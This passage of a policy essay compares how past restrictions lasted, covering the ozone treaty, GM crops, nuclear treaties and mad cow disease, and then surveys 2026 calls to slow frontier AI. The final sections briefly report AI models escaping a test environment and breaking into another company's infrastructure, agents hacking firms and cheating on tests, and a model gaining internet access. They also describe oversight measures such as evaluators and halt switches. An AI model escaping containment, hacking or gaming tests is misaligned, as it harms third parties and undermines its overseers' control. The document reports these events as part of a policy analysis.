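Under the treaty, governments report their own production, and no international inspectors check the figures. Scientists detected the violation because they had been sampling the air for decades, both for research and for the treaty. Their network had gaps, and they never located the source of the rest of the increase. China responded partly because the violation was detected, but also because it had a reputation to protect in a treaty with universal membership and had received money from the fund to close its CFC plants.

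In their January 2023 scientific assessment, the Protocol's experts expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs trap heat. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* puts the warming avoided at 0.1 to 0.2°C so far and 0.5 to 1.0°C by the middle of the century. The larger figure is based on the pessimistic assumption that production would have grown by more than 3% every year without a treaty.

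### Methyl bromide: the same treaty with a different result

The treaty's procedures cannot fully explain its success, because they worked much less well for methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Governments brought it under the Protocol in 1992 and later set 2005 as the end date for industrialised countries. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, compared CFCs with methyl bromide to learn why the methyl bromide phase-out stalled.

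The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on CFCs and methyl bromide differed mainly in whether industry stood to gain. Gareau calls the Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers, who had profitable alternatives on the way. Methyl bromide producers did not, and American growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. The US government had led the campaign against CFCs, but it defended its farmers over methyl bromide and in 2003 threatened to leave the treaty.

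The exemptions for CFCs and methyl bromide also differed. A country could keep using CFCs only where the use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society, as with some asthma inhalers. For methyl bromide, governments accepted a "critical use" if a grower had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would cause significant market disruption. So a farmer's costs became grounds for an exemption. The phase-out was due to be complete in 2005, but for that year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 use.

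Experts also helped less with methyl bromide than with CFCs. Companies supplied many members of the Protocol's technical panels for both chemicals. Industry's experts helped make CFC substitutes workable, but by Gareau's account those working on methyl bromide disputed whether the alternatives were good enough, and the uncertainty favoured delay. Natural sources also release methyl bromide, which made it harder to show how much damage its use in farming did.

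The comparison is useful because the treaty, its members and its voting rules were the same. But the chemicals differed in both the strength of the evidence and the cost of giving them up, so the comparison cannot show that money was the cause.

Gareau expected later phase-outs to be "unlikely at the worst, sluggish at best" if they brought no clear gain for the United States. The methyl bromide phase-out was sluggish. Exemptions shrank as growers adopted other treatments, and the last American exemption for strawberries covered 2016, eleven years after the deadline. The use of methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods such as timber was exempt from the start and continues. The treaty's yearly review of exemptions eventually overcame resistance from farmers, but only as their alternatives improved.

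### GM crops: a halt that ended and a restriction that stayed

The five governments that announced the EU's halt on approvals in 1999 had asked for rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, which removed the official reason for the halt. On 19 May 2004 the European Commission authorised Bt11, a GM sweetcorn, for import and sale but not for planting. According to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004), national governments could not reach a qualified majority for or against it, so the decision fell to the Commission.

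Within days the manufacturer, Syngenta, announced that it would not sell the sweetcorn. Food companies had made clear that they would not stock it, and a Syngenta director said the approval made no financial difference, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004). The formal restriction had ended, but the food companies' refusal kept the product off the shelves.

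In September 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a complaint against the EU by the United States, Canada and Argentina. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that the EU had applied a de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also found that national bans on approved products lacked adequate risk assessments. But it told the EU to comply only if the moratorium had "not already ceased to exist". *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a legal commentary, criticised the panel for not deciding whether the moratorium had ended. The ruling confirmed that the halt had been illegal but did not create a market for the crops.

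Approvals for planting remained rare. The European Parliament noted in 2015 that governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against any GM authorisation since the 2003 rules took effect, so each decision went back to the Commission. The Commission usually approved imports but was much more reluctant to approve crops for planting in Europe. In February 2014, for example, nineteen governments opposed the insect-resistant maize 1507 and only five supported it. The opponents did not have enough weighted votes to reject it, but the Commission never authorised it.

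In the 25 years to April 2015, the EU authorised three GM crops for planting. Only one authorisation was still valid, for the insect-resistant maize MON810, which grew on 1.5% of the EU's maize land, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2015)176* (2015).

That spring, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) let EU countries openly ban the planting of an approved crop for reasons other than health or environmental safety. A country can first ask the manufacturer to exclude its territory and, if the company declines, impose its own ban. NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* lists 19 of the 28 members as opting out for all or part of their territory. World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* reported that none of the five countries then growing MON810 chose to ban it, so the opt-outs had no immediate effect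 on farming. They mattered legally, because national bans no longer needed the scientific evidence that the WTO panel had found missing.

| Year | MON810 maize in the EU (hectares) | Countries growing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 136,338 | Spain, Portugal, Slovakia, Czech Republic |
| 2021 | 100,927 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2022 | 69,910 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2023 | 48,225 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2024 | 70,317 | Spain, Portugal |

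The figures up to 2022 come from *Europe*, by Inf'OGM, a news service critical of GM crops, and the later ones come from Anses, the French food safety agency. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports that farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025. That is about 3,000 times the area planted with GM crops in the EU in 2024.

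Campaigners did not cause the recent swings in the planted area. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, attributes the 2023 low largely to drought and to competition from crops that need less water, and the recovery to fuller reservoirs. MON810 is also useful only where the corn borer, a moth, is a serious pest. But the restriction is why farmers in other areas have no other GM crop to choose.

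Several things now keep the restriction in place without much protest. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) states that an application for approval can cost several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. Few companies will spend that much on a crop that most governments may ban. Livestock farmers might have pressed hardest for a change, but they have little reason to because they can import GM soya and maize as feed.

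### The EU's new law on gene editing

Newer tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, have opened a gap in these rules. They let plant breeders alter a plant's own genes at a chosen spot without adding DNA from an unrelated species. French farmers' and environmental groups, led by the union Confédération paysanne, went to court to bring such plants under the GM rules, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed.

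The victory lasted eight years as law, until the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on plants made with certain "new genomic techniques" on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants stay under the old rules until it begins to apply on 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

The law sorts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Authorities will check that a plant qualifies and then treat it almost like any other. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that countries can still ban the planting of category 2 crops. Seed bags for category 1 plants must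 carry a label, and organic farmers may not use either category.

In *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing growing evidence that such plants are safe, and they hoped for crops that would withstand drought and disease. They also found the old rules hard to enforce, because a laboratory often cannot tell an edited gene from a natural mutation. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who welcome the reform, report that about 92% of known applications involve the simplest kind of edit, which standard tests generally cannot distinguish from a natural change.

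But the EU barely changed the original restriction. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law, and lawmakers saw no sign that its requirements for them needed to change. Category 1 also excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce an insecticide, the main traits of the soya and maize that European campaigners fought in the 1990s.

Opponents are now contesting the details. Robinson and Antoniou told the Commission in September 2026 that the law's criteria were not enough on their own to show that a plant could have arisen naturally (*Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou*, 2026). The Commission has until July 2028 to decide what evidence breeders must supply.

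### Nuclear weapons: deep cuts without lasting treaties

The American freeze campaign never won the restriction it asked for, so it has to be judged by the narrower limits that followed. The most durable is the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year. In 1992 the US Congress ordered a nine-month halt, allowed a few tests after that, and required testing to end in 1996 unless another country continued. One of the sponsors was Senator Mark Hatfield, who had introduced the freeze resolution with Edward Kennedy ten years earlier. President George Bush disliked the measure but signed it because Congress had attached it to a spending bill that also paid for a large physics project in Texas.

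President Clinton extended the halt, and in 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the United States continued the halt in practice, and by October 2025 it had gone 33 years without a nuclear test explosion. That month President Trump announced that the country would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

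The weapons laboratories helped to make the halt in nuclear testing last. They had long opposed a test ban, and Clinton offered them a programme of supercomputers, lasers and experiments to check that old warheads would still work. The institutions most likely to demand a return to testing therefore had a substitute for it, funded with billions of dollars a year. The United States had also carried out more tests than any other country, so a worldwide halt preserved its advantage.

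Governments reduced their nuclear arsenals through treaties. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads by its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550. The world's stock of warheads fell from more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s to fewer than 10,000 by 2025, not counting retired weapons. The end of the Cold War did more than any campaign to make these cuts possible. The United States also paid to dismantle weapons in the former Soviet republics, much as the ozone fund paid poorer countries to change their factories, and it bought uranium from about 20,000 Russian warheads to use as reactor fuel.

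The missile treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build hundreds of missiles in the same range. The treaty had provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended in 2001, and the commission meant to settle disputes did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Neither government therefore had a trusted way to resolve the accusation when it came.

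Inspections under New START began in 2011 but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021. When it expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty limited the two largest arsenals for the first time since 1994. Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles.

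These limits lapsed although the danger remained. But the earlier cuts outlasted the treaties, because nobody can quickly restore tens of thousands of dismantled warheads.

### What made limits last

| Restriction | Position in 2026 | Did the danger remain? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | In force but much looser | Only for some experiments |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | In force and much stricter | Yes |
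| Methyl bromide phase-out | Mostly complete, about a decade late | Yes |
| EU halt on GM approvals, 1999 | Ended in 2004, but only one crop grown | Never shown for approved crops |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Ended in 2019 | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Expired in 2026 | Yes |

New evidence about risk best explains what happened to the NIH guidelines and much of the tightening of the ozone treaty. Such evidence mattered less when the dispute was about something other than risk. European governments kept opposing GM crops after safety assessments had cleared them, partly because their voters saw no use for the crops. The nuclear treaties collapsed even though no one had found that nuclear weapons had become safer.

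Substitutes have more consistently helped restrictions last. CFC makers, spray manufacturers, weapons laboratories and European food companies could all use them to comply and still do their work. Strawberry growers could not comply cheaply, and they held out for a decade. But a substitute can lose its value when circumstances change. In 1987 the United States could give up medium-range missiles on land because it had others on ships and aircraft. By 2019 its military wanted land-based ones again to counter China.

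Verification helped only when someone could act on the result. After scientists detected illegal CFC-11, China stopped the production, partly because it had little to lose by ending a small illegal trade. When American intelligence detected what it believed was a banned Russian missile, Russia kept it, in part because it regarded the missile as important to its defence. Verification itself was the problem with the EU's gene-editing law, which officials had trouble enforcing when no laboratory test could reveal a violation.

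Veto points make it harder to change what happens by default, whether that keeps a restriction in place or ends it. A GM crop needs authorisation to be grown in the EU, so it stays out of the fields if governments deadlock and the Commission then fails to act. New START had a fixed end date, so deadlock let it expire. The US Senate refused to approve the test-ban treaty, but it could not make a president resume testing. It also could not easily keep a president in the missile treaty, because recent presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. For anyone designing a restriction, the default may matter as much as how strict the rule is.

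The most durable limits also gave some organisation a continuing reason to defend them. The ozone treaty has a secretariat, expert panels and a fund, and there are companies that sell substitutes. NIH still runs a biosafety office, and every laboratory it funds must maintain a safety committee. The missile treaty had little such support after its inspections stopped, and the mass movements that had demanded it had faded long before. A standing organisation is not enough by itself, however. Industry experts used the methyl bromide panels to question the alternatives.

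These causes overlap, and six restrictions are too few to rank the causes with confidence. The ozone treaty had all of them, so nobody can tell which were necessary for it to last.

### Whether it matters who began a restriction

Whether a restriction began with campaigners or with elites is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Scientists and officials began both the recombinant DNA rules, which were soon relaxed, and the ozone treaty, which was later expanded. Campaigners did much to bring about the EU's halt on GM approvals, which ended after five years, but the wider restriction on planting has lasted more than 25 years. Protesters supplied the central demand of the missile treaty, and heads of government signed it. The treaty remained in force after the protests ended and the Soviet Union collapsed, but it eventually failed.

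Whether a restriction came from the public or from elites may better predict how it changes after reassuring evidence. NIH began loosening its guidelines within three years because the specialists who ran them wanted to do the experiments. The EU took until 2026 to loosen its rules for edited plants and has kept them for older GM crops. One reason is that European governments had written their voters' objections into law, which made the rules hard to change when new safety data arrived. This makes protection more secure if the danger is real, but it also makes an unnecessary rule harder to correct.

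Public pressure produced lasting limits when campaigners' demands became part of a procedure that continued without them, such as the city permit in Cambridge or the EU's authorisation system. When campaigners won only a promise or a delay, as in Rifkin's lawsuit, the effect ended once officials met the immediate objection. Restrictions started by experts followed the same pattern, as the biologists' voluntary pause lasted seven months, while the committees that replaced it still operate fifty years later.

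## The mistakes that publics and experts make

A restriction can last for decades and still be a mistake if it stops something safe or pushes people towards something more dangerous. Critics of public pressure say frightened voters produce such rules, and often cite restrictions on GM food and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants. Critics of expert control reply that specialists overlook real dangers, as British officials did with mad cow disease.

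### The argument from accuracy

The argument against public pressure runs as follows:

1. People react more strongly to dread and injustice than to measured risk.
2. Politicians respond to what voters fear, whether or not it is what is most likely to hurt them.
3. So rules made under public pressure tend to miss the real hazard.

Psychologists have good evidence that lay people and experts rank dangers differently. In research that Paul Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, while lay people also considered whether a danger was unfamiliar, catastrophic or forced on them. Slovic did not treat the lay rankings as simple error, since people can reasonably care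 about more than the number of deaths.

Politicians often respond to fear itself. The five governments that held up GM approvals in 1999 gave public confidence as one of their reasons. A rule made this way misses the hazard only if people fear the wrong thing, so each case has to be checked separately. Parents were right to fear fallout in the early 1960s, when strontium-90 was building up in their children's teeth. Americans who gave up CFC sprays in 1975 were right about the ozone layer years before anyone could measure the damage.

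### Is GM food safe?

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), one of the largest reviews on the subject, found no substantiated evidence that eating the GM crops then on sale was riskier than eating conventional ones. Its committee examined almost 900 publications on GM maize, soya and cotton, and heard from 80 speakers with differing views. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after funding some 130 research projects over 25 years.

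Critics object that nobody has followed large groups of people who eat GM food over many years, and the committee accepted that no long-term study had addressed the question directly. It relied partly on comparing North America, where people have eaten GM food widely since the mid-1990s, with western Europe, where they mostly have not. Food Business News reported that long-term trends in specific diseases did not differ between the two regions. This comparison would probably have revealed a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

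The committee did find a serious problem on farms, where many weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller that most GM crops could survive, and some insects to the crops engineered to kill them. It also thought regulators should look at a plant's new traits, not at how breeders produced them. European law did the opposite for decades, so a harmless GM plant had to go through a long approval process when a conventionally bred plant with the same trait did not.

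Europe seems to have lost fairly little by refusing GM crops. The National Academies found that farmers who adopted them generally made more money and lost less of their harvest to insects. But American yields had risen no faster after the crops arrived than before. European consumers lost little, though some farmers gave up a profit.

The campaigners, then, were probably wrong about the risk of eating GM food. They also objected that a few companies would control the seed supply, and no safety review can settle that objection. The committee saw no health reason to require labels on GM food, but it similarly said the decision involved "value choices that technical assessments alone cannot answer".

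### Golden Rice

Restriction may have done much more harm in poorer countries. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of the vitamin blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but farmers have hardly grown it.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice, and they blamed the rice's opponents. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone disputed the blame, arguing that the rice was not ready because breeders had struggled to put the trait into local varieties without lowering yields. The early history supports his argument. A version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene as the original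 appeared only in 2005, and breeders later had to abandon one promising line because the inserted gene had damaged the plant. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but the researchers had others. Opponents can still share the blame for strict rules that slowed every step.

Their responsibility is much clearer after July 2021, when the Philippine government permitted commercial growing of Golden Rice. In October 2022 Greenpeace Southeast Asia and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to intervene, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered the developers to stop. It based its decision on the constitutional right to health and environmental protection, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

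ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* points out that food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already approved the rice. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but the approvals are on record. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine variety, appealed. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

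Nobody knows how many children the rice would have helped in that time. Opponents prefer vitamin capsules and more varied diets, which also work where they reach people. But the court stopped a product with a plausible health benefit because of a risk that several regulators had looked for and not found. The ruling fits the argument against public pressure better than anything that happened in Europe.

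### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's anti-nuclear movement began in the countryside. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the south-west, and the plant was never finished. Activists from the movement helped found the Green Party in 1980. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and later passed a law that would close each plant after about 32 years of operation.

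In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Huge demonstrations followed in Germany. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every plant by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

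Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, but Britain and France kept their reactors after the same disaster. Unlike them, Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, a party that could win votes from people's fear, and an earlier phase-out law to return to.

Merkel's government was responding mainly to concern, since the danger from German reactors had hardly changed. That May the country's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Merkel did have one reasonable argument, which was that the accident in Japan showed that a serious nuclear accident could happen in a rich, technically advanced country. Many people had dismissed Chernobyl as a product of Soviet carelessness.

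*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate of what the closures cost. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records, that predicts how much each power plant would produce under given conditions. The model was used to compare what happened with what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The paper also estimates how many people the extra air pollution killed and puts a money value on those deaths.

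They estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from air pollution. Their 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, $12 billion, with more than 70% of it from deaths. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) reported that version's death toll as 1,100 a year. People arguing about nuclear power often cite that number, usually without mentioning that it comes from the earlier paper.

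The total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. The 2019 figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, and halving that value would bring the total below $8 billion. Researchers infer the deaths from the known effects of air pollution, so doctors cannot identify which patients died because of the closures.

Other objections concern the comparison itself. The Social Democrats and Greens had already scheduled the closures, so the 2011 decision mostly brought them forward, and the harm it causes should shrink as the original closing dates pass. Supporters also say that giving up nuclear power helped build the political will for wind and solar energy. Germany could also have prevented some of the deaths by closing its coal plants faster.

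An average cost may also hide what people fear about nuclear accidents. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, and a voter might reasonably pay extra to rule that out. But Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest available estimates of what Germany saved on accident risk and nuclear waste were far smaller than their 2019 total. In the published version, they concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the accident risk significantly to think the closures worthwhile.

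Even allowing for these objections, closing the reactors before the coal plants very probably caused more deaths than it prevented, though how many more is uncertain. This makes Germany the best example of public pressure aimed at the wrong hazard.

### What British officials said about beef

Critics also argue that experts may depend on the technology they judge, and that they reassure the public too soon and define the question too narrowly. The organisers of the Asilomar conference, for example, left biological weapons off the agenda. Experts' mistakes over mad cow disease in Britain had much worse consequences.

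In 1986 vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a disease that destroys the brain and that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. British civil servants soon wondered whether people could catch it from beef. Ministers knew of this concern by 24 February 1988 but did not tell the public, as the agriculture minister Nick Brown later told Parliament (Hansard, 2001). Brown was describing his political opponents, but he was drawing on the findings of an official inquiry.

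In 1989 a scientific working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would harm people, partly because scrapie, a similar disease, had been present in sheep for centuries without infecting the people who ate them. The working party also warned that if it was wrong, the consequences would be extremely serious. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and rarely mentioned the warning. In May 1990 the minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. That month scientists announced that a cat had died of a similar disease, a sign that BSE might cross between species in a way that scrapie had not.

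Some local councils took beef off school menus in 1990 for fear of BSE, and ministers called such fears groundless. In March 1996 the government linked BSE to a human illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal. The national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025) lists 178 deaths from it, with a peak of 28 in 2000 and the most recent in 2016. According to The Telegraph, by autumn 2000 the crisis had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion and farmers had destroyed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution.

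Experts could also overestimate a danger. In 2000 a team of epidemiologists at Oxford calculated that as many as 136,000 people might eventually die of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry, which took 30 months and filled 16 volumes. He found that ministers and officials had not lied. They believed the risk was remote and were anxious to prevent panic, so they followed what the report called "an approach whose object was sedation". According to The Independent, even people who could see the potential danger felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen.

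This reassurance weakened the government's own precautions. In 1989 it had banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. But nobody had made clear to slaughterhouse workers and inspectors that lives might depend on the ban, and many of them applied it carelessly.

The inquiry gives less support to the charge that the experts were serving an industry. Phillips concluded that the ministry responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe had not made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The apparent conflict of interest between these roles may still have influenced what officials found easy to believe, but they could have made the same mistake without it.

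One expert error also helped to cause a public error. GM soya was probably safe, but Europeans' suspicion of it was a sensible response to how officials had behaved over beef.

### Who has the right to decide?

Many people think that those exposed to a risk have a claim to decide on it, even if experts would judge it better. The philosopher David Estlund put the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Experts can estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special authority on whether the benefit justifies the risk or who should bear it, because those are questions of value.

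The strongest reply is that restrictions also expose people to risks, and often different people. If exposure to a risk gives someone a claim to be heard, these people have one too. Germans who feared a reactor accident could vote against nuclear power, but some of the people who breathed the extra coal smoke lived in neighbouring countries and could not vote there. Filipino children with too little vitamin A did not take part in the Golden Rice case.

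The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions. A guilty verdict would be unacceptable if the jury had ignored the evidence, however representative its members were. By the same reasoning, a majority that has not looked at the evidence has a weak claim to impose serious harm on others.

Under these replies, the public rather than experts still decides which risks are worth taking, but it must hear the evidence and consider the people whom a restriction would harm. British officials also failed that standard, because they withheld the information the public needed to choose.

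### Arrangements that reduced both kinds of error

The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closest to avoiding the mistakes of both publics and experts. They heard both sides and added local inspection to the federal rules. As a result, they avoided a ban that later evidence would have shown to be unwarranted, and they did not have to take the universities' word that the laboratories were safe.

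The ozone treaty's expert panels help governments avoid banning a chemical without considering what would replace it. The panels regularly review substitutes as well as the science, which also gives them a chance to catch their own errors. German politicians had no comparable routine for weighing reactors against the coal plants that would replace them.

Openness about uncertainty should help too. The BSE inquiry advised that "uncertainty can justify action" and that scientific committees should not soften their findings to avoid alarming people. Britain had by then moved food safety to a separate body, the Food Standards Agency. Just Food reported that the agency promised never again to withhold vital information about risks, though this promise is weak evidence that decisions improved. The European focus groups on GM food had found that people took uncertainty for granted, so officials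 probably had less reason to fear a panic than they thought.

Bringing citizens or moral authorities into a decision isn't enough if it happens too late. In 2011 Merkel appointed an ethics commission of church leaders, politicians and academics, which reported within two months that Germany could replace nuclear power with less risky energy sources in about ten years. By then the oldest reactors had shut. The Cambridge council, by contrast, had paused the disputed experiments without deciding their future, so its review board could still recommend allowing or banning them.

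## Who is pressing for limits on frontier AI

AI company employees and chief executives, as well as senators and street protesters, are now calling for limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their demands range from research into ways of slowing development later to an immediate halt. By 5 December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law meeting any of these demands.

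Much of the alarm is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even faster. People who fear it think development could become too fast for anyone to check that new systems are safe. They also worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

### The employees' letter

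On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 soon afterwards, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

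The signatories wrote that the world "lacks" the tools to set a common pace, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. The blogger thezvi endorsed their request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but wanted to go somewhat further.

The signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals without making their models any safer, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request also committed them to nothing, which helps explain why executives could sign it alongside worried researchers.

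### Amodei's September call

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the leading AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

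Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and resigned. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both statements appear on Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the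 danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would try to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to the country.

### The November plan and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into a five-part outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, so that people had time to examine the stronger model.

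According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for the law.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe.

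Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks's charge has some basis, because a large company can afford auditors and resident inspectors more easily than a small one, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But a compulsory wait would hurt whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

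Other critics think Anthropic asks too little of itself. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers.

### Company halts

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

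In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also described a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's halts show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and each halt lasted two weeks or less.

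### What governments have done and proposed

The US government had already delayed some models before the September calls. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These are among the few cases in which officials have held back a frontier model, and neither involved a new law from Congress.

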